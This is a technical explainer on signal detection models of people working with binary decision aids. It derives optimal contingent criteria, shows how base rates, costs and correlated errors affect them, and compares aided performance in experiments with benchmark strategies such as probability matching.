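The operator in the main example moved the criterion to −0.63 after an alarm and +0.63 after silence. To judge whether these shifts were too small or too large, the analyst can use Robinson and Sorkin's contingent criterion model to work out how far the criterion should have moved. The optimal version of the model describes an operator who knows how accurate the aid is, reads the evidence no better than before, and sets the two criteria to minimize either the number of errors or the total harm they cause.

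### From the aid's output to a criterion

The derivation starts with P, the probability of a signal given the aid's output. In the running example, Bayes' rule gives a P of 93.3% after an alarm and 6.7% after silence. Before looking at the raw data, the operator should believe that a signal is present with probability P.

The operator then looks at the data. Any given strength of evidence is more likely to occur on signal trials or on noise trials, and the ratio of those two likelihoods is the likelihood ratio. To make as few errors as possible, the operator should say yes whenever a signal is more probable than not, all things considered. That happens when the likelihood ratio exceeds

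β* = (1 − P) / P

After an alarm, β* is 0.067/0.933, or about 1/14, so the operator should accept the alarm unless the evidence is at least 14 times as likely under noise as under signal. After silence, β* is 14, and the operator should say yes only if the evidence is more than 14 times as likely under signal as under noise.

The last step turns this ratio into a position on the evidence scale. If x is the strength of the evidence, measured from the midpoint between the two curves, the signal curve has its mean at d'/2 and the noise curve at −d'/2. Dividing the height of one normal curve by the height of the other gives a likelihood ratio of e^(d'x). Setting this equal to β* and solving for x gives

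c* = ln(β*) / d'

Here d' is the operator's unaided sensitivity, not the aid's. In the running example, ln(β*) is −2.64 after an alarm, so c* = −1.32, and after silence c* = +1.32. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to the experiment in *Leaving money on the table* (2025), describes the same steps.

Unequal costs change only the second step. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the general formula, in which V is the value of each outcome to the operator:

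β* = [(1 − P) / P] × [V(correct rejection) − V(false alarm)] / [V(hit) − V(miss)]

The second fraction is the cost of a false alarm relative to the cost of a miss. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, call it U. Written with logarithms, the whole model becomes a sum:

c* = [ln((1 − p)/p) + ln U − ln L] / d'

Here p is the base rate, and L is the probability of the aid's output on a signal trial divided by its probability on a noise trial. For an alarm, L is the aid's hit rate divided by its false alarm rate. For silence, L is the aid's miss rate divided by its correct rejection rate.

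The base rate and the costs shift both criteria by the same amount in the same direction, so only the aid's output separates them. As Meyer and Kuchar point out, the optimal difference between the two values of ln(β) therefore depends only on the aid. The difference in c also depends on the operator, because the formula divides by d'. An operator with d' = 1 should set c at −2.64 and +2.64, twice as far apart as an operator with d' = 2, because weaker evidence should carry less weight against the same aid.

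The best criterion need not move equally far after an alarm and after silence. In Meyer and Kuchar's example, the operator and the aid both have d' = 1, the aid is slightly lenient (c = −0.3), and a false alarm costs half as much as a miss. Without an aid, the best criterion is −0.69. An alarm lowers it by 0.63, to −1.32, while silence raises it by 1.01, to +0.31. An aid that sounds alarms readily makes many false ones, so its silence is better evidence than its alarms.

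### Team hit rate, false alarm rate and d'

The operator's final answers mix trials with an alarm and trials with silence. On signal trials the aid's hit rate fixes the mixture:

team hit rate = aid's hit rate × Φ(d'/2 − c* after alarm) + aid's miss rate × Φ(d'/2 − c* after silence)

On noise trials the aid's false alarm rate does so:

team false alarm rate = aid's false alarm rate × Φ(−d'/2 − c* after alarm) + aid's correct rejection rate × Φ(−d'/2 − c* after silence)

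In the accepted manuscript of Bartlett and McCarley, the second formula has a misprint in its last term, which should contain the aid's correct rejection rate.

In the running example, the ideal operator says yes to 99.0% of the aid's correct alarms and catches 37.5% of the signals the aid misses. The team hit rate is 0.933 × 0.990 + 0.067 × 0.375, or 94.9%. By symmetry, the team false alarm rate is 5.1%, which is also the overall error rate. Pooled sensitivity is z(0.949) − z(0.051), or about 3.27. The operator alone has an error rate of 15.9% and the aid alone 6.7%, so most of the improvement comes from having the aid. The operator's own evidence removes about a quarter of the remaining errors.

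The shift ratio, k, is the observed distance between the two criteria divided by the best distance. The operator in the main example moved 1.26 out of a possible 2.64, so k is 0.48. Meyer and Kuchar use the equivalent ratio for ln(β) as a model of trust, where values below 1 mean too little trust in the aid and values above 1 mean too much. If the operator's d' is 2 and the aid's is 3, an operator with k = 0.5 makes 7.0% errors. The pair outperforms the aid alone only once k passes about 0.54. Overshooting causes fewer errors than undershooting here, with 5.7% at k = 1.5 and 6.4% at k = 2, because an operator who moves too far ends up copying an aid that is better than the operator. With a weak aid, overshooting is the greater risk. Meyer and Kuchar show that an operator who overtrusts such an aid can do worse than with no aid.

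### Why the ideal operator often follows a wrong aid

When the aid sounds a false alarm, the ideal operator rejects it only if the evidence falls below −1.32. Most noise evidence is not that low, because the noise distribution has its mean at −1. Evidence at that mean favours noise by about 7 to 1, which is too weak to outweigh the alarm's 14 to 1 in favour of a signal. The operator therefore accepts 62% of the aid's false alarms and the same percentage of its misses.

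These errors look like automation bias, but the operator could not avoid them without making more errors elsewhere. Over the 2,000 cases in the main example, the actual operator made 146 errors, 48 of which were omission or commission errors. The ideal operator would make only 103 errors, but about 84 of them would be omission or commission errors.

The next table shows the ideal operator's results with four unbiased aids that differ in accuracy. The operator has d' = 2, signals are as common as noise, and misses and false alarms are equally serious.

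| Aid accuracy | c* after alarm / silence | Follows the aid when it is wrong | Overrides the aid when it is right | Total error | Error of the aid alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | ∓0.20 | 21% | 11.5% | 15.4% | 40% |
| 85% | ∓0.87 | 45% | 3.1% | 9.3% | 15% |
| 93% | ∓1.32 | 62% | 1.0% | 5.1% | 6.7% |
| 96% | ∓1.59 | 72% | 0.5% | 3.4% | 4% |

As the aid improves, the ideal operator follows a larger share of its errors but makes fewer errors overall. Omission and commission errors still fall, from 85 per 1,000 cases with the 60% aid to 29 with the 96% aid, because the better aid is wrong less often. An analyst who compares aids by the share of their errors that operators accept would find more "bias" with the better aid even if every operator were ideal.

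The top row also shows that the 60% aid lowers the ideal operator's error rate by only half a percentage point from the unaided 15.9%. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable, and found that the two more reliable aids improved people's discrimination.

An operator who follows a wrong aid may still be using the evidence badly, because the best rate of following also depends on how good the operator's own evidence is. With the 93% aid, an ideal operator with d' = 1 would follow 98% of its errors, but one with d' = 4 would follow only 9%. An omission or commission rate is therefore informative only when compared with the ideal rate for the same operator, aid and task. Skitka's students knew that their instruments were always accurate, so following 65% of the directives that the instruments contradicted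 is hard to defend as good use of the evidence, unless looking at the instruments would have hurt their performance on the tracking task too much.

### Rare signals and costly misses

The table assumes that half the cases contain a signal. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that automated detectors often have a low predictive value in the field, even when they are very sensitive and have strict thresholds. If one case in a hundred contains a signal, ln((1 − p)/p) is 4.60, and the best criteria both rise by half of that, or 2.30. The criteria are then +0.98 after an alarm and +3.62 after silence, so the ideal operator should be stricter than an unbiased one even after an alarm.

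In 10,000 such cases the aid sounds about 754 alarms, of which 93 are correct. The ideal operator says yes to 47 of the correct alarms and 16 of the false ones, and almost never says yes when the aid is silent. Minimizing errors therefore means missing 53 of the 100 signals and making 16 false alarms, for a total of 69 errors. The aid alone would make 668 errors, and a person who always said no would make 100.

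Wickens and Colcombe describe the "cry-wolf" effect, in which operators respond less to an aid's alarms as its false alarm rate rises, and may come to ignore the aid. Some of this behaviour may be optimal under the model. An operator who disregards half of all correct alarms would be minimising errors if a miss were no worse than a false alarm, even though this looks negligent after an accident.

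A miss usually costs far more than a false alarm, and Wickens and Colcombe say designers set thresholds low for that reason. Costs enter the formula in the same way as the base rate, so the two can cancel out. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, ln U is −4.60 and the criteria return to −1.32 and +1.32.

| Share of signals | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | c* after alarm | c* after silence | Commission rate after a false alarm | Omission rate after a miss by the aid | Team miss rate | Team false alarm rate |
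|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | −1.32 | +1.32 | 62% | 62% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 1% | 1 | +0.98 | +3.62 | 2% | 99.6% | 52.5% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 10 | −0.17 | +2.46 | 20% | 93% | 17.5% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 99 | −1.32 | +1.32 | 62% | 62% | 5.1% | 5.1% |

With the last row's criteria, 10,000 cases produce about 5 misses and 508 false alarms. That is more than seven times as many errors as in the second row, but the total cost is only a fifth as high when a miss counts 99 times as much as a false alarm.

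With the same operator and the same aid, the ideal omission rate thus runs from 62% to almost 100%, and the ideal commission rate from 2% to 62%. An analyst has to settle the base rate, the payoffs, and whose payoffs they are before calling any criterion wrong. Meyer and Kuchar assume that the operator and the whole system have the same payoffs, but an inspector who gets complaints for every needless stop and rarely hears about a miss has different ones. Such an inspector may have chosen the best criterion for their own payoffs rather than the system's, and more training in the use of the aid would not change that.

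### Meyer and Kuchar's approximation

Working out the team's d' takes several steps, and Meyer and Kuchar offer a shortcut. They computed the highest possible team d' for many combinations of operator and aid by adjusting both the aid's threshold and the operator's criteria. They then looked for a simple formula that fitted the results.

Their starting point was an older result by Pollack and Madans for two detectors that pool their evidence in full, without reducing it to yes or no. In that case the team's d' is the square root of the sum of the two squared sensitivities. A binary aid throws away some of its evidence, so Meyer and Kuchar subtracted a term for the loss:

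team d' ≈ √(d'(operator)² + d'(aid)² − 0.3 × d'(operator) × d'(aid))

The formula accounted for 99.7% of the variance in the computed values. For the running example it gives √(4 + 9 − 1.8), or 3.35, while the exact value is 3.27. The corresponding error rates are 4.7% and 5.1%. The formula slightly overestimates the pair's d' when the aid is the better detector. For an operator with d' = 1 and an aid with d' = 2, it gives 2.10, while Meyer and Kuchar's exact value is 2.06. The aid's threshold does not explain the gap in the running example, since moving it away from c = 0 in either direction would lower that pair's d'.

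This approximation is close enough for a quick estimate of whether an aid is worth buying, but too rough for judging an operator who already performs near the limit, because someone who used the aid perfectly would seem to fall short. It also ignores the base rate and costs. At a 1% signal rate, with equal costs and the aid's threshold unchanged, the exact team d' is 2.88, which is lower than the aid's own 3 even though the team makes about a tenth as many errors as the aid. Comparing expected errors or costs directly is therefore safer when signals are rare.

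In Meyer and Kuchar's calculations, a second detector helps most when the two are about equally good. Two detectors that each have d' = 1 can reach a combined d' of about 1.3, whereas an aid with d' = 0.5 raises an operator with d' = 1 only to 1.08. In the running example, fully pooling the graded evidence would give a d' of 3.61, the most that could be achieved with an aid that reports how likely a signal is.

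The model also assumes that an alarm does not change the operator's two evidence curves. Meyer and Kuchar cite an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto suggesting that people may work on a different ROC curve when there is an alert, perhaps because they examine the case more carefully. The analyst can account for this by using a separate d' for each output, but the result is then the best criterion for the operator's actual level of care, not for the unaided level.

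### When the operator and the aid make the same mistakes

The team formulas multiply the aid's rates by the operator's. This is correct only if the operator is equally likely to detect a signal whether the aid caught or missed it, and equally likely to give a false alarm whether or not the aid gave one. Statisticians call this conditional independence. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes it as an idealised setting in which neither the person nor the algorithm has access to the other's output when forming a judgment. Keeping their judgments separate does not guarantee independence, however, because a blurred image or a shared sensor can mislead both.

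In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, Elvers and Elrif (1997) had people monitor a system for abnormal states with an automated alarm while also doing a tracking task. They varied whether the information the person saw and the information the alarm used were independent, partly independent or dependent. The combined sensitivity of person and alarm fell as the dependence grew, and the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks. Elvers and Elrif thought the more dependent conditions were probably closer to real life.

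In the running example, suppose the random variation in the operator's evidence has a correlation of 0.5 with that in the aid's, while both keep the same d'. An operator who uses the criteria of −1.32 and +1.32 will then follow the aid on 93% of its errors instead of 62%, because the operator's evidence tends to mislead on the same cases. Total error rises from 5.1% to 6.8%, which is slightly worse than copying the aid. With a correlation of 0.25, total error is 6.1%.

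Better criteria would hardly help. With the correlation at 0.5 the best ones are about −1.86 and +1.86, and they only bring the error rate back to that of the aid. Sorkin (2002), in *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making*, gives the limit for a team of any size that pools graded evidence perfectly. For two members whose evidence has a correlation of r, it reduces to

team d' = √[(d₁² + d₂² − 2r × d₁ × d₂) / (1 − r²)]

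If the operator's sensitivity is 2 and the aid's is 3, their best combined sensitivity falls from 3.61 when their evidence is independent to 3.06 when it has a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, the operator adds almost nothing to the aid's sensitivity.

When the aid is the weaker detector, correlation between its errors and the operator's makes the best criterion shift smaller rather than larger. If the aid has d' = 1 and the same operator's errors are independent of the aid's, the best criteria are −0.40 and +0.40, and the error rate drops from 15.9% to 14.0%. If the correlation is 0.5, the operator's evidence already contains everything useful in the aid's, so the best policy is to ignore the aid. An operator who still moves the criterion by 0.40 errs on 17.5% of trials, more than with no aid.

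Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this mistake correlation neglect. In their example, a disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the chance of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. But if both flags rest on the same reading of the same X-ray, the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who treats them as independent counts the same evidence twice. In their model, an AI whose evidence overlaps moderately with a person's can make that person's decisions worse unless it is accurate enough to outweigh the double counting.

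Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists treated AI predictions as independent of their own information and also gave them too little weight. These two mistakes can offset each other or add up, depending on which detector is better, so a shift ratio below 1 is not enough to tell which of them an operator is making.

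Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, argue that building aids to imitate human experts may be misguided, because such aids tend to fail where the experts do. In their example, the aid is right 70% of the time, the user is right 60% of the time, and the user accepts 70% of correct advice and 30% of wrong advice. If the user's accuracy stays at 60% after rejecting advice, the pair is right 74% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 67% when the user is never right where the aid is wrong. Lehner and colleagues report a drop of only one percentage point, from 68%, but the 68% does not follow from the inputs they list.

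It is also hard to make an existing aid's errors differ from people's. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that, across a range of forecasting benchmarks, current models did not naturally have the error pattern needed for a person and a model together to outperform either alone. Prompts meant to produce errors opposite to people's had little effect.

To find out whether the operator and the aid tend to make the same errors, an analyst can use the unaided sessions in which the aid runs but the operator cannot see its output. The analyst should check signals and noise separately, because pooling them can hide a dependence or create a false one. If errors are independent, the unaided operator in the running example should miss about 16% of signals, whether or not the aid detected them. With a correlation of 0.5, the operator would miss 49% of the signals that the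 aid missed and 14% of those it detected.

If the rates differ, the same sessions can give better criteria than the formula, provided the operator gave confidence ratings. The analyst counts signal and noise cases at each level of confidence, using only the cases on which the hidden aid would have sounded an alarm. When misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best criterion after an alarm is the level at which signals begin to outnumber noise. The same count for cases on which the aid would have stayed silent gives the other criterion. This method does not assume independence or normal curves, but it needs many cases on which the aid was wrong.

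## Comparing aided performance with benchmark strategies

If the operator in the running example used both criteria perfectly, their error rate would be 5.1% instead of 7.3%. This difference measures the remaining room for improvement, but it doesn't compare the operator with someone who follows a cruder rule, such as always copying the aid. Bartlett and McCarley (2017) compared people's performance with seven benchmarks, each of which is the performance a stated strategy would reach given the operator's unaided sensitivity and the aid's sensitivity.

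### The seven strategies

Two of the benchmarks suppose that the aid reports how strong its evidence is. In optimal weighting, the operator averages that evidence with their own, giving each a weight in proportion to its sensitivity:

d' = √[d'(operator)² + d'(aid)²]

This is the full pooling of evidence described earlier, and it gives 3.61 in the running example. Uniform weighting gives both sources the same weight, as someone might who didn't know which was better:

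d' = [d'(operator) + d'(aid)] / √2

Averaging equally gives a d' of 3.54, so not knowing the right weights reduces sensitivity only slightly here. The reduction is larger when the two sensitivities are far apart. With the same aid, an operator whose d' was below about 1.24 would do better by copying the aid than by averaging equally.

The other five benchmarks need only a yes or no from the aid. The best contingent criterion, worked out above, gives 3.27. A simpler rule is to say yes if either the operator or the aid says yes:

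hit rate = 1 − (1 − operator's hit rate) × (1 − aid's hit rate)

The false alarm rate follows the same formula, with false alarm rates in place of hit rates. The pair detects 98.9% of signals but gives false alarms on 21.5% of noise cases, so d' is 3.09 and c is −0.76. The opposite rule, which requires a yes from both, has the same d' and a c of +0.76.

An operator who relies on the better detector ignores the aid if their own d' is higher and copies the aid's judgments otherwise. The team's d' is then the larger of the two, which is 3 here.

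In the last two strategies, the operator settles disagreements at random. If the operator adopts the aid's answer in a share q of disagreements,

hit rate = q × aid's hit rate + (1 − q) × operator's hit rate

and the false alarm rate again has the same form. In the coin flip strategy, q is 0.5. In probability matching, q equals the aid's accuracy, 0.933 here. The name comes from guessing experiments in which people who know that one outcome occurs 93% of the time predict it on about 93% of trials, although predicting it every time would be right more often.

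| Strategy | Team d' | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 3.61 | 3.6% |
| Uniform weighting | 3.54 | 3.9% |
| Best contingent criterion | 3.27 | 5.1% |
| Yes if either says yes | 3.09 | 11.3% |
| Rely on the better detector | 3.00 | 6.7% |
| Probability matching | 2.91 | 7.3% |
| Coin flip | 2.42 | 11.3% |
| Operator alone | 2.00 | 15.9% |

Strategies rank differently by d' than by errors. Saying yes whenever either the person or the aid says yes has a higher d' than the aid alone, but it produces far more errors because the rule is so lenient. When signals and noise are equally common and both detectors are unbiased, this rule makes exactly as many errors as settling disagreements with a coin flip, because yes is the right answer to half of the disagreements.

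Optimal weighting, uniform weighting, the contingent criterion and the either-says-yes rule all assume that the operator's errors are independent of the aid's. The other three benchmarks do not need this assumption, because their hit and false alarm rates depend only on how often each detector is right on its own. If errors tend to coincide but the analyst assumes independence, the more demanding benchmarks will usually be too high, and operators will seem to waste more of the aid's help than they do.

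The archived manuscript of the 2017 paper contains two misprints besides the one in the contingent criterion's false alarm rate. The optimal weighting formula omits the squares, which would give a d' of 2.24 in the running example, less than that of the aid alone. The formula for c has a minus sign between the two z scores instead of a plus. With the minus sign, c always equals −d'/2, so an unbiased operator with d' = 2 would appear to have a lenient criterion of −1.

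### Three experiments with a 93% accurate aid

Bartlett and McCarley asked students and other adults at an Australian university to imagine they were geologists sorting a fictional mineral. Each sample was a square of random blue and orange dots, with 52% of one colour on average, and participants judged which colour dominated. The aid had a d' of 3 and no bias, as in the running example. Participants knew it was right 93% of the time and that they were free to disagree with it.

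The aid gave its judgment before the sample appeared. After 50 practice trials alone and 50 with the aid, each participant completed 100 trials alone and 100 with the aid, in an order that varied between participants. They learned after each trial whether they had been right. In Experiment 1 (40 participants), the aid named a colour and gave a number for the strength of its evidence. In Experiment 2 (37 participants), it named only the colour. In Experiment 3 (36 participants), it gave both again, and participants gained five points for each correct answer and lost five for each error.

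The aid raised average d' by 0.48, 0.55 and 0.58 in the three experiments. The next table shows how far participants fell short of each benchmark, which the researchers calculated from each person's unaided d'. A negative number means participants did better than the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
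| Uniform weighting | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Best contingent criterion | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Yes if either says yes | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Rely on the better detector | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Coin flip | −0.23 | −0.28 | −0.31 | −0.27 |

Probability matching came closest, though its prediction was probably still a little too high, since the 95% interval for the combined difference ran from −0.01 to 0.22. The average hit and false alarm rates imply that participants were wrong on about 16% of trials without the aid and 10% with it. The aid itself was wrong on 7%, and most participants would have done better by copying it every time.

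The strength ratings seem to have made no difference, as people who saw them did no better than people who saw only a colour. Using the ratings required no difficult arithmetic. Bartlett and McCarley point out that participants could have deferred to the aid when its number was high and overridden it otherwise. They suggest that people ignored the numbers to save effort.

Several of these benchmarks come from research on pairs of people making joint decisions. McCarley (2020) reports in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* that people working with an aid were substantially less efficient than pairs of human collaborators. A general inability to combine two opinions is therefore less likely to explain the poor efficiency of people using an aid.

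### Different strategies can produce the same d'

The running example shows why the table doesn't establish that people use probability matching. The operator whose counts appeared earlier shifts the criterion after each output of the aid. A second operator, equally good at the task alone, uses probability matching over the same 2,000 cases.

| True state | Aid | Cases | Yes answers, shifting criterion | Yes answers, probability matching |
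|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Alarm | 933 | 884 | 923 |
| Signal | Silence | 67 | 43 | 4 |
| Noise | Alarm | 67 | 24 | 63 |
| Noise | Silence | 933 | 49 | 10 |

Both operators say yes to 927 signals and 73 noise cases, so both have a pooled d' of 2.91 and make 146 errors. But the operator who shifts the criterion makes 48 omission and commission errors combined, while the one who uses probability matching makes 126. A designer who knew only the pooled d' could not tell whether to worry about people following the aid's mistakes or overruling its correct answers.

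In this example, probability matching produces a criterion of about −1.9 after the aid says yes and +1.9 after it says no. The criteria of Bartlett and McCarley's participants were less extreme than probability matching predicted, by 1.38 after a yes and 1.33 after a no. None of the seven strategies fitted the participants' criteria after both outputs, so the close match in d' must be partly a coincidence.

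The researchers then fitted four more flexible models to the raw counts and compared them on the deviance information criterion (DIC). Lower values indicate a better balance between close fit and low complexity, and a difference of three to seven counts as considerable evidence. The either-says-yes rule scored 4,120 and relying on the better detector scored 2,652. A contingent criterion model with freely chosen criteria scored 2,375. A deference model, in which each person defers to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, scored 2,374 in its best version. The one-point difference between the last two models is too small to favour either.

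Bartlett and McCarley prefer the contingent criterion model. It estimated average criteria of −0.54 and +0.60, while the optimal values were −1.19 and +1.19, so the shift ratio was 0.48. The deference model fitted best when people's rates of deferring were spread evenly from never to always, and Bartlett and McCarley find it implausible that people would have no common tendency. They also say that participants' shifts were very consistently too small, but their intervals describe the group's average criteria, and an average shift can be clearly too small even if some people shift by the full amount.

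The participants' error rate is a reason to suspect such variation. An operator with d' = 2 and a shift ratio of 0.48 should have an error rate of about 7% with this aid, but the participants, whose unaided performance was similar, had a rate of about 10%. The half response that the researchers added to each cell can explain at most about one percentage point of the difference. If half the participants had ignored the aid and half had used it perfectly, the average shift ratio would have been 0.5 and the average error rate 10.5%. A loss of sensitivity within each output could also explain the extra errors.

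People may also switch strategies from one trial to the next. In *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) asked people to classify numerical readings, and varied the spread of the readings to make the task easier or harder. A mixture model, in which people choose randomly on each trial between using a contingent criterion and deferring to the aid, fitted better than a model of either strategy alone. If people do switch in this way, an operator's average criterion describes neither the trials on which they weigh the evidence nor those on which they accept the aid's answer.

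Someone who shifts a criterion will overrule the aid mainly when their own evidence is strong, while someone who defers at random will overrule it equally often whether their evidence is weak or strong. An analyst can distinguish the two strategies by varying how clear the signals are, or by asking for a confidence rating after each answer.

### More accurate aids and harder tasks

The 2017 experiments used only one level of aid accuracy. In their 2021 study, Bartlett and McCarley tested aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% accurate. Participants used the 60% accurate aid almost as well as possible, because the best strategy is to give such an aid very little weight. With the two more accurate aids, participants fell far short of the best possible performance.

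This pattern also shows that probability matching can predict aided performance poorly. For an operator with d' = 2 and a 60% aid, it predicts a team d' of 1.03, about half what the operator achieves alone. People who were nearly optimal cannot have done that badly. The 2017 paper suggests that designers use probability matching for rough predictions of aided sensitivity, but this makes sense only when the aid is better than the operator.

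In *Leaving money on the table* (2026), Fernando Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues varied the aid's accuracy and the task's difficulty. Each of the 127 participants worked at one level of difficulty with one aid. Aided performance fell below the best contingent criterion benchmark in every condition, and the gap was largest when the aid was most accurate and when the task was hardest. The researchers conclude that people increase their dependence on the aid too little when it is more accurate or the task is harder.

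The finding about accuracy does not require people to respond to a better aid in a proportionally worse way. Suppose an operator with d' = 2 always makes 48% of the best criterion shift, whatever the aid:

| Aid accuracy | Best d' | Operator's d' | Shortfall in d' | Extra errors per 1,000 cases | Share of possible error reduction achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.04 | 2.03 | 0.01 | 1 | 73% |
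| 85% | 2.64 | 2.47 | 0.17 | 15 | 77% |
| 96% | 3.66 | 3.22 | 0.44 | 20 | 84% |

The shortfall grows as the aid improves because underusing a better aid by the same proportion loses more performance. By the measure in the last column, however, the operator gets closer to the best result.

A constant shift ratio does not explain the finding about difficulty. With a 93% aid, an operator with d' = 1 who makes 48% of the best shift falls 0.30 short of the best d', slightly less than the 0.34 for an operator with d' = 2. But if both operators move their criteria to −0.63 and +0.63, regardless of how good their own evidence is, the operator with d' = 1 reaches a d' of only 2.01, when 3.00 was possible. The result for harder tasks therefore suggests that people do not rely on the aid enough when their own evidence is weak, as Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues argue.

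Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested aided performance on a different task. Eighty students in Tel Aviv judged from the lengths of bars whether products were faulty. Their unaided d' was about 1.8. Half then worked with an aid whose d' was 2.6, and half of that group continued to learn after each trial whether they had been right. With this feedback the students reached a d' of 2.5, equal to that of probability matching (2.50), one of the weaker benchmarks. Without it they reached only 2.0, below the weakest benchmark, the coin flip (2.16). Neither group did as well as the aid alone.

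The other half had an aid with a d' of 1.05, and their own d' fell to 1.6 with or without feedback. Wiczorek and Meyer argue that these students should have ignored the aid because it could not increase their sensitivity. Under the contingent criterion model, however, the aid could have raised d' from 1.8 to about 2.0 if errors were independent. The students who received feedback moved their criteria by about 0.6 after an alarm and 0.5 after silence, close to the best shift of 0.47, so moving the criterion too far on average does not explain why they did worse than they had alone. They may have shifted their criteria erratically, or judged the bars less well with the aid present. Fatigue is another possibility, as the aided trials always came last.

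### Choosing a benchmark

The right benchmark depends on the analyst's decision. If the decision is whether a person should review the aid's output at all, the obvious benchmark is the better of the two, person or aid, working alone. This benchmark does not assume that their errors are independent, and Bartlett and McCarley's participants fell short of it. An organisation with such results might still keep the person for legal reasons or to handle unusual cases, but it could not justify this by accuracy on the cases tested.

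The best contingent criterion is the fair standard for judging how well an operator uses a yes-or-no aid. A comparison with optimal weighting would penalize the operator for not using information that the aid never provided. Optimal weighting becomes relevant when the aid reports the strength of its evidence, or when a designer wants to know what such reports could add. The either-says-yes rule is mainly useful where a procedure works that way, for instance if any flag triggers an inspection. Its high d' does not show its bias, so the analyst should also compare its costs.

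Probability matching and the coin flip can help an organisation predict performance before it buys an aid, provided the aid is more accurate than the operator and the conditions resemble those in the experiments. Neither strategy is a standard to aim for.

If a second person is available, the analyst should also consider the tie-breaking procedure that Berger and colleagues simulated, in which neither person sees the aid's answer. If both people perform like the operator in the running example and their errors are independent, the error rate is 4.3%, lower than the 5.1% that one person could achieve by using the aid perfectly. The second person would have to judge about 20% of cases. The 4.3% figure is probably too low, because tie-breakers tend to do worse when the aid is wrong.

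The analyst should calculate the benchmark for each person and then average the results, because the formulas are nonlinear. Small samples also bias the better-detector benchmark upward. If a person and the aid both have a true d' of 3, the person's estimated d' from 100 unaided trials will sometimes be above 3 and sometimes below it by chance. Taking the larger of the two values keeps the high estimates but replaces the low ones with 3, so the benchmark averages about 3.15. A hierarchical model reduces this bias.

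### Expressing efficiency

The simplest measure of efficiency is the benchmark d' minus the observed d'. Another is the gain from the aid as a share of the gain the benchmark would have produced:

share of possible gain = (aided d' − unaided d') / (benchmark d' − unaided d')

In Bartlett and McCarley's combined data, the gain was 0.54 and the shortfall from the best contingent criterion was 0.69, so participants achieved 0.54/1.23, or 44%, of the possible gain. They achieved 65% when the benchmark was the better detector and 35% when it was optimal weighting. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst names the benchmark. The measure is also unstable when the possible gain is small. With a 60% aid, an operator with d' = 2 could gain at most 0.04, which is far smaller than the error in any realistic estimate.

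For a decision about cost, the number of extra errors per 1,000 cases is easier to interpret than either measure. A shortfall of 0.3 in d' adds many more errors when the team's error rate would otherwise be 10% than when it would be 0.1%. If misses and false alarms have different costs, the analyst should count them separately and weight each by its cost.

Speed can matter too, and d' does not measure it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, use a ratio based on response times:

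C(t) = ln F(t, unaided) / ln F(t, aided)

Here F(t) is the share of responses completed by time t. If people complete half their unaided responses and 70% of their aided ones within 600 milliseconds, C is about 1.9. Any value above 1 means that the aid made them more efficient. In the first experiment, 36 students sorted shapes with aids that were 82% or 50% accurate. C was generally near 1 when the advice was correct, so the students gained no speed from it. The researchers had excluded four participants whose accuracy on difficult shapes was below 50% when the better aid was wrong. They took this low accuracy as a sign that the participants weren't engaging with the task, but the exclusion may also have removed the people who relied on the aid most.

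### Do the results apply to trained operators?

Almost all of this evidence comes from students who spent about an hour on an unfamiliar task. Wiczorek and Meyer acknowledge that real operators are highly trained and know their automation well, but expect the basic mechanisms to be similar. One of the few direct comparisons, *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), supports this expectation, finding that students performed as well as passport officers who used the software in their daily work. But *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* notes that forensic facial examiners are exceptionally good at matching faces, and that professionals who use such systems regularly may trust them more than novices do.

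Greater skill would change the benchmark as well as the operator's performance, because an operator with a higher d' needs a smaller criterion shift. An analyst can account for this by measuring the specialist's own unaided sensitivity. It is less safe to assume that the students' shift ratio of 0.48 applies to specialists.

Short sessions could have made people more cautious. In 100 trials, a 93% accurate aid makes about seven errors, so participants had little chance to learn how the aid behaved and had to take its accuracy largely on trust. Years of experience might correct that. However, Bartlett and McCarley's participants learned the right answer within seconds of every decision, which few operators do. When Wiczorek and Meyer withheld this feedback after training, performance with the better aid dropped. Experienced operators who rarely get feedback may therefore use an aid no better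 than students who get it after every decision.

The incentives were also weak. The points in Experiment 3 had no cash value and produced no clear improvement over Experiment 1, so the study cannot show how people would act when an error could kill someone. The shortfall does extend beyond coloured dots. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* found it with X-ray images, and Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues found it with faces in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*.

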